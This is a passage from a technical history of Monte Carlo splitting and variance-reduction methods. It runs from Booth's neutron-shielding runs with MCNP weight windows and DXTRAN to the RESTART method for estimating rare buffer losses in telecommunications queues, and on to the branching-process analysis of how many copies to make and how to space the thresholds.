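In the fourth run, Booth raised the ratio in the deeper cells because the number of neutrons entering them had been falling slightly. He kept the new ratios even though the figure of merit fell from 27 to 23. At relative errors of about 25%, the figure of merit is too uncertain for that difference to mean much, and the counts showed that the new ratios spread the neutrons more evenly through the concrete.

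Neutrons also become less important as they slow down. In the fifth run, the program gave each neutron a 50% chance of survival whenever its energy fell below 5, 1, 0.3, 0.1 or 0.03 MeV. This tripled the number of histories and doubled the figure of merit. The estimate also rose by two thirds, which Booth thought deserved "caution, but not panic". A longer run of 31,617 histories brought it back to $5.59 \times 10^{-7}$, with a relative error of 7%.

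For the sixth run, he replaced absorption with a reduction in weight at each collision, which Kahn and Mann had said was usually worthwhile. This reduced the variance per history, but each history took so much longer that the run completed fewer than half as many. His rule is to leave out any technique that does not clearly improve the calculation.

A high figure of merit does not guarantee a correct answer. In *Deep-Penetration Calculations*, Thompson, Deutsch and Booth simulated neutrons crossing 200 cm of concrete with two Los Alamos codes. MCNP, which treats a neutron's energy as continuous, gave a transmitted fraction of $8.2 \times 10^{-9}$ and a figure of merit of 6.7. The other code, which sorts energies into 30 groups and uses average physical data for each, had a higher figure of merit, 11.9. But its answer, $2.2 \times 10^{-9}$, was too low by a factor of almost four, with a reported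 error of under 6%. Averaging had hidden the narrow energy ranges in which concrete is unusually transparent, and running more histories would not have corrected this.

### Keeping the numbers level

Booth recommends choosing importances so that about the same number of neutrons enter every cell. He admits that the real evidence for this is experience with similar shields, but he also argues that with too little splitting the population dies away exponentially and nothing crosses a very thick shield, while with too much it grows exponentially and a single history never ends. Since one slice of concrete is much like the next, users normally choose the same importance ratio between neighboring cells throughout, and only a ratio that keeps the population level avoids both outcomes. The best value is not sharply defined, and a second attempt usually improves on a competent first one by less than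 a factor of two.

Thompson and colleagues used trial runs to keep the neutron population roughly level. They divided their 200 cm of concrete into 10 cm cells and ran the program for half a minute with every importance set to 1. Wherever the population had fallen by half, they doubled the importance of the next cell, and in some places they multiplied it by four. After three such trials they started the full calculation, which followed 91,440 neutrons from the source. The importances rose from 1 to 4,194,304, while the number of tracks per cell stayed between about 69,000 and 181,000.

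They also tested the common rule of thumb of splitting in two at every mean free path. The rule is ambiguous because fast neutrons from the source travel about 8 cm between collisions in this concrete, while the average over all collisions is about 4.5 cm. With a splitting surface every 4.5 cm, a single source neutron had become 12,740 by a depth of 100 cm, and following them took almost a minute of computing. A spacing of 8 cm was better but still produced too many neutrons. A mean free path is the wrong spacing because many neutrons continue through the shield after colliding, so the total population falls more slowly than the number that have never collided.

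### Large jumps, narrow directions and uneven weights

Some users let the population collapse and then try to restore it with one very large importance ratio. In a direct simulation by Thompson and colleagues, 21,484 neutrons entered the concrete, 5,409 reached 50 cm, 83 reached 100 cm and none reached 150 cm. They point out that a user could in principle restore the original number by waiting until 170 cm and splitting whatever arrived there into 21,484 copies, but if the copies came from one survivor, they would all have the same energy. Splitting cannot recover the variety of energies and directions lost earlier. They consider ratios of two or four about equally good and larger ratios riskier.

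Splitting by position also fails when success depends on a narrow range of directions. From the centre of the far face of Booth's concrete, the other end of the void fills only about 1/1,300 of all directions. Copying a neutron inside the void would be useless, and copying it earlier produces more neutrons that mostly miss. In the run of 31,617 histories, only 44 neutrons entered cell 21. Booth divided each of them into a part that collided there and a part that passed through, but the detector's figure of merit was still only 2.

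He solved this with a technique called DXTRAN. At each collision in the concrete, the program creates an extra neutron that flies straight to a sphere around cell 21. Its weight accounts for the small chance of scattering in that direction and arriving without another collision. If the original neutron then heads into the sphere, the program ends it, because the extra neutron already represents that outcome. The detector's figure of merit rose from 2 to 14, but the figure for neutrons leaving the concrete fell from 45 to 12. The program now spent much of its time on extra neutrons from deep inside the shield that arrived with almost no weight, which caused the drop.

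Creating these neutrons at only a fraction of the collisions in the cells far from the void raised both figures to 34. Booth set the fraction at one in a thousand for the first four cells, although he believed one in a million was right for the first. At that rate the run would probably have created no extra neutrons in the first cell, and the results would not have revealed any mistake in his judgment of its importance. With one in a thousand, a few heavy contributions would have exposed such a mistake by making the estimate jump. The same precaution applies to Russian roulette, since a few survivors from a supposedly unimportant region are the only evidence that the user has judged it correctly.

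Splitting can also work badly with techniques that change a neutron's weight. The exponential transform, for example, lengthens flights towards the far side of the shield, shortens flights in the other direction, and corrects the weights to match. Neutrons that travel backwards for part of their history can become very heavy. Splitting by importance ratio does not depend on weight, so a heavy neutron splits into the same number of copies as a light one, and its copies remain heavier than the neutrons around them.

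When a few high-weight neutrons dominate a result, the reported error becomes unreliable. Thompson and colleagues ran the exponential transform with only a weak control on weights. After 4.6 minutes, the estimate was $5.2 \times 10^{-9}$ with a relative error of 19%. That looks usable, but the estimate is about three standard errors below the result from splitting. After 10 minutes, the estimate was $8.2 \times 10^{-9}$ and the relative error had risen to 27%. A relative error that grows during a run means that a rare, high-weight neutron has just arrived and that more may be missing. Booth recalls that some users called the exponential transform the "dial an answer technique" because so many had trouble with it.

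### Weight windows

A weight window gives each cell a range of weights, with a lower and an upper limit, instead of a single target weight. The program splits neutrons above the range and plays Russian roulette with those below it. Booth set the lower limit at 0.5 divided by the cell's importance, the upper limit at five times the lower, and the weight of roulette survivors at three times the lower. In a cell of importance 8, the window runs from 1/16 to 5/16. A neutron of weight 1/2 becomes two of weight 1/4, while one of weight 3/64 survives roulette with probability 1/4 and then has weight 3/16. The program can apply the window at collisions as well as at boundaries, and the limits can depend on energy as well as position.

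When he set the window from the cell importances alone, it performed about as well as ordinary splitting. To set it by energy too, he needed the importance of neutrons in each energy range in each cell, more than a hundred numbers in all. MCNP could estimate these during a run. The importance of a cell is the average score that a neutron of weight 1 produces after entering it, so the program divides the total score of the neutrons that entered, including their descendants' scores, by the total weight that entered. It can do this only for cells from which some neutron went on to score. The user therefore needs a run that already gets neutrons through the shield before the program can calculate better settings.

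By this point Booth had found a mistake in his source and replaced that source with a harder one, which emits 95% of its neutrons at 2 MeV and 5% at 14 MeV. The next table gives results for neutrons leaving the concrete. Each run took about 4.6 minutes, with DXTRAN switched off.

| Techniques in use | Estimated fraction | Relative error | Figure of merit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Window by cell | $3.66 \times 10^{-8}$ | 19% | 6 |
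| Window by cell and energy | $4.48 \times 10^{-8}$ | 7.0% | 43 |
| The same, with source energies to match | $4.92 \times 10^{-8}$ | 5.4% | 75 |
| The same, with the window corrected | $5.09 \times 10^{-8}$ | 5.5% | 72 |
| The same, with the exponential transform | $4.85 \times 10^{-8}$ | 4.1% | 126 |
| Exponential transform without the window | $4.05 \times 10^{-8}$ | 35% | 1 |

In the second run, neutrons started with weight 1, but the window in the first cell ran from 9 to 45 at 2 MeV and from 0.05 to 0.25 at 14 MeV. The program therefore wasted effort playing roulette or splitting as soon as each history began. Booth then started 90% of the neutrons at 14 MeV with weight 1/18 and the other 10% at 2 MeV with weight 9.5, which put both groups inside their windows from the start.

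The correction in the fourth run shows how a user can find a mistake. The program had left many of the window's limits blank because no neutron from those cells and energies had scored, and Booth filled them in by hand from the pattern of their neighbours. He then noticed that the number of neutrons rose sharply around cells 6 and 7 before falling again. The program had set the limit for the fastest neutrons in cell 6 to 0.00034, although the limits on either side were 0.0048 and 0.0012, so neutrons entering that cell were splitting far too much. When he raised the limit to 0.0022, the rise disappeared. The fault had not been apparent from the figure of merit, which fell slightly after the correction.

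The last two rows compare the exponential transform with and without the window. Without it, the estimate after 80,000 histories was $2.75 \times 10^{-8}$ with a reported error of 31%, about 2.5 standard errors below the value from the run with the window. The window splits a neutron before its weight grows large enough to dominate the result.

### Predicting the cost before the run

For a simple enough shield, a designer can place splitting surfaces without trial runs by calculating the variance and computing time in advance and choosing the surfaces that minimise their product. Everett and Cashwell did this for a slab that absorbs neutrons without scattering them. *Minimizing the Cost of Splitting in Monte Carlo Radiation Transport Simulation* (Juzaitis, 1980) starts from their analysis.

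The calculation is short for one splitting surface. Suppose a neutron reaches the surface with probability $a$ and a copy crosses the rest of the slab with probability $b$. The program makes $m$ copies at the surface, and calculating each flight costs one unit of work, whether the flight starts at the source or at the surface. The variance per history times the expected work per history is then

$$ab\left[\frac{1-b}{m} + b - ab\right](1+am).$$

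In a slab ten mean free paths thick with the surface in the middle, splitting each neutron that reaches the surface into two copies halves this product compared with direct simulation. The best number of copies is about 148, which reduces the product by a factor of 37. Making so many copies is harmless here only because all the neutrons that reach the surface are alike. In a slab one mean free path thick, two copies make the product about 1.5 times larger than in direct simulation, because so many neutrons get through anyway that the copies add more work than information.

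Scattering makes the problem much harder, since a neutron's expected score then depends on its direction and it may cross a splitting surface many times. Juzaitis derived equations for the mean score, the mean squared score and the computing time per history in a slab with scattering, first for one surface and then for several. He solved them with ONETRAN, a program that calculates neutron flow numerically without random sampling. He could then search for the best surface positions and splitting ratios without simulating each candidate, and compare them with placement by rule of thumb.

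A rough solution of such equations is good enough for setting importances, and a designer who could solve them accurately would hardly need the simulation. Thompson and colleagues also ran ONETRAN on their 200 cm of concrete, with energies in 30 groups, and its answer was less than a third of MCNP's. Spread over twenty cells, that error is about 6% per cell, which would hardly matter because a broad range of importance ratios works well. By the 1990s, researchers had automated this approach with programs that first solve an approximate version of the problem numerically, then use the result to set the weight windows and the source energies together, so that neutrons start inside their windows. Engineers have applied it to reactor pressure vessels and spent-fuel casks.

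MCNP is still used and developed, and the manual for version 6.3.2, by Kulesza, Adams and colleagues (2026), came out in May 2026. Shultis and Bahadori (2024), in *An MCNP Primer*, teach splitting by cell, weight windows, the exponential transform and roulette on energy, all of which Booth covered in his talks four decades earlier. Some other transport codes can now also place the splitting surfaces during the run, based on how far the simulated particles get.

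## From shields to telecommunications: the RESTART procedure

Around 1990, telecommunications engineers needed to estimate probabilities as small as that of a particle passing through a thick shield. They were designing broadband networks using asynchronous transfer mode (ATM), a standard that carries all data in short, fixed-length packets called cells. A switch holds arriving cells in a buffer until the outgoing line is free, and drops any cell that finds the buffer full. According to Görg and Schreiber's *The RESTART/LRE Method for Rare Event Simulation*, designers had to guarantee that switches dropped no more than one cell in a billion, or even one in ten billion. In 1991 Manuel and José Villén-Altamirano published RESTART, a form of splitting that engineers soon applied to this problem.

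An exact formula gives the loss probability for the simplest queues, but it assumes that customers arrive independently, whereas network traffic comes in bursts. Görg and Schreiber simulated three queues, each offered 40% of the traffic it could handle, and sized the buffers for a loss probability of about $10^{-9}$. With independent arrivals and a fixed service time, 12 places were enough. Exponentially distributed service times raised this to 21. With a fixed service time but correlated arrivals, the buffer needed 36 places, so a designer who ignored the correlation would have built it at a third of the necessary size.

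Direct simulation was too slow to check such designs. At a load of 80%, a queue with independent arrivals and 34 places loses about 8 customers in 100,000, and a program that simulates 10,000 arrivals a second needs about five minutes to estimate that loss probability with a relative error of 10%. With 85 places, the loss probability falls to $9.3 \times 10^{-10}$ and the computing time rises to 324 days.

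Most researchers turned to importance sampling, which Heidelberger's *Fast Simulation of Rare Events in Queueing and Reliability Models* describes as the general approach to simulating buffer overflows and system failures. But a suitable change of probabilities depends on the details of each network, so they had to look for a new one for each type of model.

### Bayes, a telephone network and the name RESTART

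Splitting had reached queueing simulation two decades earlier. In *Statistical Techniques for Simulation Models*, Bayes (1970) introduced a method that marks some of a system's states as an importance region and repeats the part of the simulation that follows an entry into it. The method was called importance sampling, but it leaves the model's probabilities unchanged and is a form of splitting.

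Hopmans and Kleijnen (1979), in *Importance sampling in systems simulation: a practical failure?*, tried the method on a telephone network in which callers share groups of lines. They wanted to estimate the probability that a caller finds every line busy, which was between 0.1% and 5%. The variance went up even after they worked out the best length for the importance region and the best number of repetitions.

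The network was a poor test, because the event was not rare enough. A formula that the Villén-Altamiranos later derived gives the greatest factor by which RESTART can reduce the computing time for an event of probability $p$:

$$G = \frac{1}{p\,(1-\ln p)^2}$$

It assumes that there are no overheads, that the thresholds are as close together as possible, and that all states at a threshold are equally promising. For $p = 5\%$ it gives 1.25, so at the upper end of their range, Hopmans and Kleijnen could have saved at most a fifth of the computing time. The factor is 16 for $p = 0.1\%$ and 17 million for $p = 10^{-10}$.

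For practical reasons, they also began the importance region immediately after a call had been blocked. Repetitions that start there show how the congestion develops afterwards but produce no new ways for it to arise. The statistician Tim Hesterberg later gave a different explanation, which was that the weights in a run added up to 1 only on average. This makes estimates of many quantities vary more, though it does no harm when the quantity is nearly always zero.

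The Villén-Altamiranos named the method RESTART (REpetitive Simulation Trials After Reaching Thresholds) and supplied the theory it had lacked. In 1991 they derived the variance and the gain for one threshold, and in 1994 they extended the analysis to several. Villén-Altamirano and Villén-Altamirano (2011), in *The Rare Event Simulation Method RESTART*, credit Bayes with introducing the method and list the earlier splitting of Kahn and Harris as a precedent. They write that before 1991 there were only a few applications, which achieved poor gains or failed outright.

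It is less clear what they knew in 1991. Hodgson and colleagues count RESTART among the independent rediscoveries of splitting, but the 2011 account does not claim independence from Bayes, and it was written too late to settle the matter. Other telecommunications researchers made both connections in the 1990s. Görg and Schreiber traced RESTART back through Bayes to Kahn's importance sampling in 1996, and Garvels and Kroese (1998), in *A Comparison of RESTART Implementations*, noted that it resembled the 1951 method. The 1979 telephone study also shows that specialists in the field knew of Bayes's work long before RESTART. On this evidence, RESTART is better described as a revival of Bayes's method than as a new discovery.

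Splitting also appeared in other fields. Grassberger's polymer method simulates the growth of a chain molecule one unit at a time, copying promising chains and discarding unpromising ones. In computer graphics, Arvo and Kirk (1990), in *Particle Transport and Image Synthesis*, took Russian roulette and splitting from neutron transport textbooks and applied them to simulated light rays. They also pointed out that graphics programs were already splitting rays, since a ray that hit a glass surface often became one reflected and one transmitted ray.

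Their example of when to split follows the same logic as Kahn's use of splitting for shields. Suppose a ray bounces off nine mirrors before it reaches a matt surface. Each bounce takes one unit of computing, and so does each path followed from the surface. Following four paths instead of one raises the total computing from 10 units to 13. If all the variance arises after the surface, the four paths reduce it to a quarter, so splitting there cuts the work-normalised variance by about two thirds.

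### The procedure and a short run

RESTART simulates one long trajectory, the main trial, and adds extra trials whenever the system crosses a threshold towards the rare event. For a single queue, the thresholds are queue lengths. In a network, they are values of an importance function, which measures the system's progress towards the event. The user chooses the thresholds and, for each threshold $i$, a number of trials $R_i$.

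1. The program runs the main trial as in direct simulation, with weight 1.
2. When a trial rises across threshold $i$, the program saves the complete state of the system and runs $R_i$ trials from it, each with $1/R_i$ of the previous weight.
3. All but the last of these trials end when they fall back below threshold $i$.
4. The last one continues below the threshold, and the program multiplies its weight by $R_i$ again.

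The same steps apply when any of these trials reaches the next threshold. A trial between thresholds $i$ and $i+1$ therefore always has weight $1/(R_1R_2\cdots R_i)$, however it got there. If the main trial lasts $N$ time slots and all the trials together spend $N_A$ slots in the rare state, which lies above the last of $M$ thresholds, the estimated fraction of time in that state is

$$\hat p = \frac{N_A}{N\,R_1R_2\cdots R_M}.$$

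In this example, a buffer can hold five cells and has thresholds at 2 and 4. There are two trials at the first threshold and three at the second. The aim is to estimate the fraction of time the buffer is full. The table shows a made-up run slot by slot.

| Part of the run | Cells in the buffer | Weight | Weighted time full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main trial begins | 0, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Retrial from the crossing of 2 | 2, 3 | 1/2 | 0 |
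| First retrial from the crossing of 4 | 4, 5, 4 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Second retrial from the crossing of 4 | 4 | 1/6 | 0 |
| Last trial from the crossing of 4 | 4, 5, 5, 4 | 1/6 | 2/6 |
| The same trial, below 4 | 3, 2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Main trial resumes from the crossing of 2 | 2, 3, 2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Main trial, below 2 | 1, 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 |

The program saves the state when the main trial reaches 2 and runs one retrial from there. This retrial reaches 4, so the program saves that state too and runs three trials from it. The first two end when they fall to 3. The last one continues with its weight restored to 1/2 and ends when it falls to 1. The main trial then resumes from the state saved at 2.

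The buffer is full for three slots, each of weight 1/6, for a total weight of 1/2. The main trial lasts ten slots, so the estimate is 1/2 divided by 10, or 5%. The buffer never fills during the main trial, so a direct simulation following the same path would give an estimate of zero.

Because the program finishes one trial before it starts the next, it needs to store only one state per threshold. Retrials must stop at the same simulated time as the main trial. If the simulation ends at slot 1,000, a retrial that starts at slot 990 may run for only ten more slots. Otherwise the retrials would have more time than the main trial to reach the rare event, and the estimate would be too high on average.

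A shielding program uses Russian roulette at outward crossings, whereas RESTART always lets exactly one trial from each set survive below the threshold. The weights follow the same pattern in both methods, but in RESTART the main trial can never die out.

Zimmermann, in *RESTART Simulation of Colored Stochastic Petri Nets*, tested the procedure on a queue with a load of 50%, where the probability of finding 20 or more customers is $1/2^{20}$, or $9.5 \times 10^{-7}$. He set a threshold at every second customer. The queue is a quarter as likely to be at or above each threshold as the one before, so he used four trials at each. After 10,000 samples the relative error was about 6%, whereas direct simulation did not produce the event in 50,000 samples. These choices are less obvious in other models. According to Garvels and Kroese, the 1994 analysis led to a crossing probability of about $e^{-2}$,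 which corresponds to about seven trials per threshold.

A burst of arrivals may carry a queue over two thresholds in a single step. The Villén-Altamiranos treat this as two crossings, so with four trials at each threshold the program runs sixteen trials from the same state. In *Implementation of Importance Splitting Techniques in Stochastic Petri Net Package*, Tuffin and Trivedi instead split only at the highest threshold reached. A trial's weight then depends on the jumps it has made as well as on its current level, so the program has to store the weight with each trial.

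### Time spent full and the chance of filling up

A network operator usually wants to know what fraction of cells the switch loses over months of operation. The random walks in the opening section gave the probability that a queue reaches some length before it next empties. That probability can differ from the fraction of cells lost, even in a very simple queue.

Take a queue with a load of 50% and room for 20 customers in total, and measure time in average service times. The probability that it fills up before emptying, once a customer has arrived, is about $9.5 \times 10^{-7}$, as for the walk with odds of one to two. An idle period lasts two units on average and a busy period also lasts two, so a complete cycle lasts four. When the queue is full, it stays full for one unit on average before a customer leaves. It then fills up again before emptying about half the time, so a cycle in which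 it fills up at all contains two units of full time on average. The long-run fraction of time spent full is therefore

$$\frac{9.5 \times 10^{-7} \times 2}{4} \approx 4.8 \times 10^{-7}.$$

If a program stops each trajectory when the queue first reaches 20, it misses the time the queue then spends full, including return visits. It could instead let the trajectories run until the queue empties, add up the weighted time spent full and divide by the length of a cycle. This works for one queue, which empties often. But a network of a hundred busy queues may almost never be completely empty, and without a state it regularly returns to, there are no cycles to average over.

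RESTART needs no cycles, because the main trial can run as long as the user likes and the program can split it at every new rise. If the program split only at first crossings and let every copy run to the end, a long simulation would soon fill with low-weight copies of a queue that had since emptied, like the neutrons that turn back in a shield. The Villén-Altamiranos consider this the main weakness of the older method and say it limited the method to short simulations. But Kahn and Harris had also mentioned splitting at every inward crossing, so the criticism applies to only one version of their method.

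First-crossing splitting is the natural choice for estimating the probability that an event occurs before a trajectory ends. Tuffin and Trivedi also use it to estimate the average time until the event first occurs. In their method, an attempt ends when the system either reaches the event or returns to its starting state. They divide the average length of an attempt by the probability that it reaches the event. For the queue above, this gives 4 divided by $9.5 \times 10^{-7}$, or about 4.2 million service times. The average length is easy to estimate by direct simulation, so only the probability requires splitting.

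Readers cannot always tell from a method's name which quantity a program estimates. Garvels and Kroese, for example, use "RESTART" for a procedure that estimates the probability of reaching a level before returning to zero.

### What retrials have in common

Like other copies with a common ancestor, retrials from an unusually favourable saved state all tend to succeed. For a simple case with two stages, Garvels and Kroese give a formula that shows how much this matters. Suppose that the program runs $n$ retrials from each saved state, $r$ in total, and that the probability of success from a saved state $S$ is $q(S)$, with mean $\bar q$. The variance of the estimated success rate is

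$$\frac{1}{r}\Big[\,\bar q\,(1-\bar q) + (n-1)\,\mathrm{Var}\,q(S)\Big].$$

The first term is the variance of $r$ independent trials. The second is due to the shared starting states and grows with the number of retrials from each.

For example, suppose that half the saved states have a 2% chance of success and the other half 18%, so the average is 10%. If 10,000 retrials were independent, the relative error would be 3.0%. With ten retrials from each of 1,000 saved states, it is 3.8%, and with a hundred from each of 100, it is 8.5%. A program that treats the retrials as independent reports about 3% in every case, so in the last case its confidence interval should be almost three times as wide.

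More retrials cannot remove this part of the error. With one threshold and $R$ trials from each crossing, the variance formula of the Villén-Altamiranos multiplies the variance of a direct simulation of the same length by

$$\frac{1}{R} + s\,q\,\frac{R-1}{R},$$

where $q$ is the probability of being in the rare state given that the system is above the threshold. The number $s$ measures how much of the variance comes from the crossings themselves. It is often around 1 when all the states at the threshold are equally promising, and much larger when they differ widely. With $q = 0.001$ and $R = 100$, the variance falls by a factor of 91 if $s = 1$, but only by a factor of 17 if $s = 50$. However large $R$ becomes, the expression never falls below $sq$, because the retrials say nothing about crossings that the main trial did not make.

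The way a programmer writes the simulation also affects how much the retrials have in common. Suppose cells arrive in bursts of random length. If the program draws the length of each burst when its first cell arrives, a state saved mid-burst already contains the number of cells still to come, so every retrial from that state receives the same number. The Villén-Altamiranos advise deciding after each cell whether the burst continues, or drawing the remaining length afresh for each retrial. The same applies to service times. The new draw must account for what has already happened, so a service that has lasted three seconds must get a total time longer than three seconds.

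The simplest way to get a reliable error estimate is to repeat the entire simulation several times, including all the retrials, and calculate the variance between the repetitions. Each repetition counts as one result, so the calculation accounts for the correlation within a repetition. Tuffin and Trivedi use this method in their software.

### RESTART/LRE

Görg and Schreiber instead measure the correlation while the program is running. Their method, RESTART/LRE, combines RESTART with Schreiber's earlier LRE (limited relative error) algorithm. The user sets the largest acceptable relative error, and the program runs until its estimate of the error is below that limit.

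Suppose the program has recorded the queue length at $n$ arrivals, and $v$ of these values were at or above some level. It also counts the number of times, $c$, that the queue dropped from that level or higher to below it. From these counts it calculates the correlation $\rho$ between successive observations and the relative error $d$:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{c/v}{1-v/n}, \qquad d = \sqrt{\frac{1-v/n}{v}\cdot\frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho}}.$$

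If high values always occur singly, then $c = v$, and for a rare level $\rho$ is close to zero, so the error is nearly the same as for independent observations. If high values come in runs of ten on average, $c/v$ is 1/10 and $\rho$ is about 0.9, so the program needs 19 times as many observations for the same precision. In the queue with 85 places, correlation increases the number of observations needed by a factor of about 17 at middle levels, but only 2.6 at the full buffer.

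With one threshold, RESTART/LRE runs in two parts. The first estimates the probability that the queue is at or above the threshold, and the second estimates the probability of a loss given that it is. The squared relative errors of the two parts add up, so for an overall error of 10% each part runs until its error is about 7%. For the 85-place queue, Görg and Schreiber calculated that the best threshold was 42 customers. The two parts would then need 87 million observations instead of 280 billion, which would cut the run time from 324 days to 2.4 hours.

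They also simulated queues whose exact answer is known, at a load of 40% with an error limit of 3%. The last column gives the number of observations they calculated for direct simulation.

| Places in the buffer | Thresholds | Estimated loss probability | Exact value | Observations | Direct simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 1 | $1.09 \times 10^{-9}$ | $1.06 \times 10^{-9}$ | 342 million | $1.9 \times 10^{12}$ |
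| 21 | 9 | $1.03 \times 10^{-9}$ | $1.06 \times 10^{-9}$ | 2.7 million | $1.9 \times 10^{12}$ |
| 50 | 5 | $2.98 \times 10^{-21}$ | $3.04 \times 10^{-21}$ | 514 million | $6.6 \times 10^{23}$ |
| 50 | 22 | $3.02 \times 10^{-21}$ | $3.04 \times 10^{-21}$ | 13.9 million | $6.6 \times 10^{23}$ |

At 10,000 observations a second, the last of these runs takes 23 minutes, and direct simulation would take about two trillion years. In the smaller queue, going from one threshold to nine reduced the work by a factor of 127. With the larger number of thresholds, the gain in each queue is about a third of the ideal gain $G$.

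These are favourable cases, because a single queue has an obvious measure of progress and the saved states are much alike. RESTART/LRE takes a shortcut that depends on this. When the queue falls below the threshold in the second part, the program resets the queue length to the threshold and draws the remaining service time at random from those recorded in the first part, instead of restoring a complete saved state. Görg and Schreiber assume that the resulting distortion is negligible. In a network, where the lengths of the other queues affect what happens next, resetting one queue this way could give the wrong answer however small the reported error was.

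### Letting retrials fall further

When a queue's length hovers around a threshold, the program repeatedly saves its state and starts new retrials. Saving and restoring take time, especially in a model with many variables. One remedy is hysteresis, which gives each threshold a second, lower boundary where retrials end. With a threshold at 10 and a lower boundary at 8, a trial that dips to 9 and returns to 10 does not split again. The program starts new retrials only after a trial has fallen below 8 and risen back to 10.

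After comparing RESTART with splitting in a 2018 paper, José Villén-Altamirano proposed prolonged retrials in *An improved variant of the rare event simulation method RESTART* (2019). These retrials end only after falling several thresholds. One trial from each set still survives and takes over the weight of those that end, so the estimate remains unbiased. A trial that has just fallen below its threshold is still quite likely to return. Standard RESTART continues only one trial from that point, with the full weight, while the new variant continues several with smaller weights, which reduces the variance but takes more computing.

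The depth is the number of extra thresholds a retrial may fall before it ends. At depth 0, a retrial ends as soon as it falls below its own threshold, as in the original RESTART. If the depth is at least the number of thresholds, every retrial continues until it falls below the lowest one, and it splits again only if it gets higher than before. RESTART is then the same as first-crossing splitting, with each trajectory ending when the queue returns to the bottom.

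In *Replicating Restart with Prolonged Retrials*, Budde and Hartmanns added the variant to two simulation programs, FIG and modes, and reran the original experiments. The table gives computing times in seconds for an event of probability $4.86 \times 10^{-15}$ in a system of two queues in series. Each run continued until the 95% confidence interval extended 0.5% to either side of the estimate.

| Depth | Original results | Original code, adapted | modes | FIG |
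|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,906 | 1,930 | 988 | 4,202 |
| 1 | 2,107 | 1,654 | 939 | 4,000 |
| 2 | 2,091 | 1,959 | 1,175 | 4,379 |
| 3 | 2,287 | 2,319 | 1,322 | 5,448 |
| 4 | 3,188 | 2,638 | 1,626 | 6,402 |

Times can be compared only within a column, because the programs and computers differ. The original results show a saving of 28% at the best depth. In the reruns the best depth was always 1, and the saving was 14% with the adapted code and 5% with each of the other programs. Greater depths needed fewer samples, but each sample took longer. First-crossing splitting would probably be slower still on this model, since the times rise steadily from depth 2 onwards. Budde and Hartmanns warn that the experiments, most of which were much less precise than this one, are too few and too variable to establish which depth is best.

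Their first attempts also had errors that were hard to notice. FIG's estimates became too low as the depth increased, because the published description was ambiguous about where prolonged retrials should end. FIG also calculated some weights from a trial's current level. That is correct in standard RESTART, but a prolonged retrial can drop a level without regaining weight, so its weight depends on the level at which it last split. On some models the resulting error was too small to distinguish from ordinary random variation. They found the first mistake by comparing estimates at different depths, which should agree, and resolved the second only after obtaining the original source code.

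The one remaining discrepancy was for three queues in series with non-exponential service times. The published estimates were about $7.0 \times 10^{-15}$ at every depth, while FIG, modes and the adapted original code all gave between 8.1 and $9.6 \times 10^{-15}$. Since even the adapted original code did not reproduce the published estimates, Budde and Hartmanns suspect a mistake in the published figures or in the description of the model.

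## Choosing the number of copies and thresholds

Before a splitting run, the user must decide how many copies to make at each threshold and how far apart to space the thresholds. Booth chose importances that kept the number of neutrons constant from cell to cell, mainly because this had worked in similar shields. In 1999 Glasserman and colleagues proved that a constant population is the right aim for a broad class of models, and calculated how much efficiency is lost by missing it. Both results built on the resemblance Kahn and Harris had noticed in 1951 between splitting and a branching process.

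### Trajectories as generations

Suppose there are $k$ thresholds, the last of which is the rare event. A trajectory that has reached one threshold reaches the next with probability $p$, whatever happened to it earlier. The program makes $R$ copies of each trajectory that reaches a threshold. The trajectories that reach the same threshold form one generation of a population. On average, $Rp$ of a trajectory's copies reach the next threshold and become its children. The program begins each family by starting $R$ trajectories from the initial state. It estimates the probability of the rare event by dividing the number of trajectories in the family that reach it by $R^k$, the largest number possible.

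The simplest case is $Rp = 1$, in which every generation has an expected size of one. If $Z$ trajectories reach a threshold, the program starts $RZ$ copies there. Given $Z$, the number of these that reach the next threshold has mean $Z$ and variance $RZp(1-p) = Z(1-p)$, which averages $1-p$. Each threshold adds this amount to the variance of $Z$, so the variance after $k$ thresholds is $k(1-p)$. Since the mean is one, this is also the relative variance, the square of the relative error, for a single family.

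The work is easy to count if each segment, meaning the part of a trajectory from one threshold to either the next threshold or failure, costs one unit. A family has $R$ segments per stage on average, so

$$\text{relative variance} = k(1-p), \qquad \text{work} = kR = \frac{k}{p}.$$

Their product, $k^2(1-p)/p$, is the work-normalised variance divided by the square of the probability being estimated. Dividing this product by the square of the desired relative error gives the number of segments to simulate.

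A probability of $10^{-6}$ can be estimated with $p = 0.1$, $R = 10$ and $k = 6$. One family then has a relative variance of 5.4 and requires 60 segments, so reaching a relative error of 10% takes 540 families, or 32,400 segments. Direct simulation needs 100 million runs for the same error, averaging 1.11 segments each because a tenth of them get past the first threshold. Splitting is about 3,400 times more efficient. Lowering the probability to $10^{-12}$, with twelve thresholds, multiplies the work by four for splitting and by a million for direct simulation.

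The number of successes varies widely between families, even when the average is one per family. In the example with six thresholds, about three quarters of the families die out before the rare event, and the rest produce about four successes each. Lagnoux (2006), in *Rare Event Simulation*, notes that with $Rp = 1$ every family would eventually die out if there were infinitely many thresholds. A run therefore needs many families, and each counts as one observation in the error calculation.

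The proof also covers models in which a trajectory's chance of reaching the next threshold depends on the state in which it arrives, if the number of arrival states is finite. Suppose trajectories arrive at each threshold in state A or B. From A, a copy reaches the next threshold in A with probability 0.1 and in B with probability 0.2. From B, these probabilities are 0.2 and 0.4. After the first threshold, two thirds of the arrivals are in B, so the average success rate is one third of 0.3 plus two thirds of 0.6, or 0.5, and the program should make two copies. In general, the right number of copies is the reciprocal of the spectral radius, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of these probabilities. The proof does not cover a pair of queues that can both grow without limit, and splitting can fail badly there if the thresholds are based on the wrong quantity.

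*A Splitting Method for SDE Terminal-Law Estimation* (2026) applies splitting to the whole distribution of a process's final value, and still cites the 1999 analysis for the advice to keep the population stable.

### Too few copies and too many

If $Rp$ is not one, write $\mu$ for its value. The same reasoning, stage by stage, gives

$$\text{relative variance} = (1-p)\left(\frac{1}{\mu} + \cdots + \frac{1}{\mu^k}\right), \qquad \text{work} = \frac{1}{p}\left(\mu + \cdots + \mu^k\right).$$

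When $\mu$ is below one, each generation is smaller than the last, and the relative variance grows geometrically with the number of thresholds. When $\mu$ is above one, the population and the work grow geometrically instead. The extra work achieves little because all members of a family, even one of thousands, descend from the same $R$ starting trajectories, so the family's relative variance never falls below $(1-p)/\mu$.

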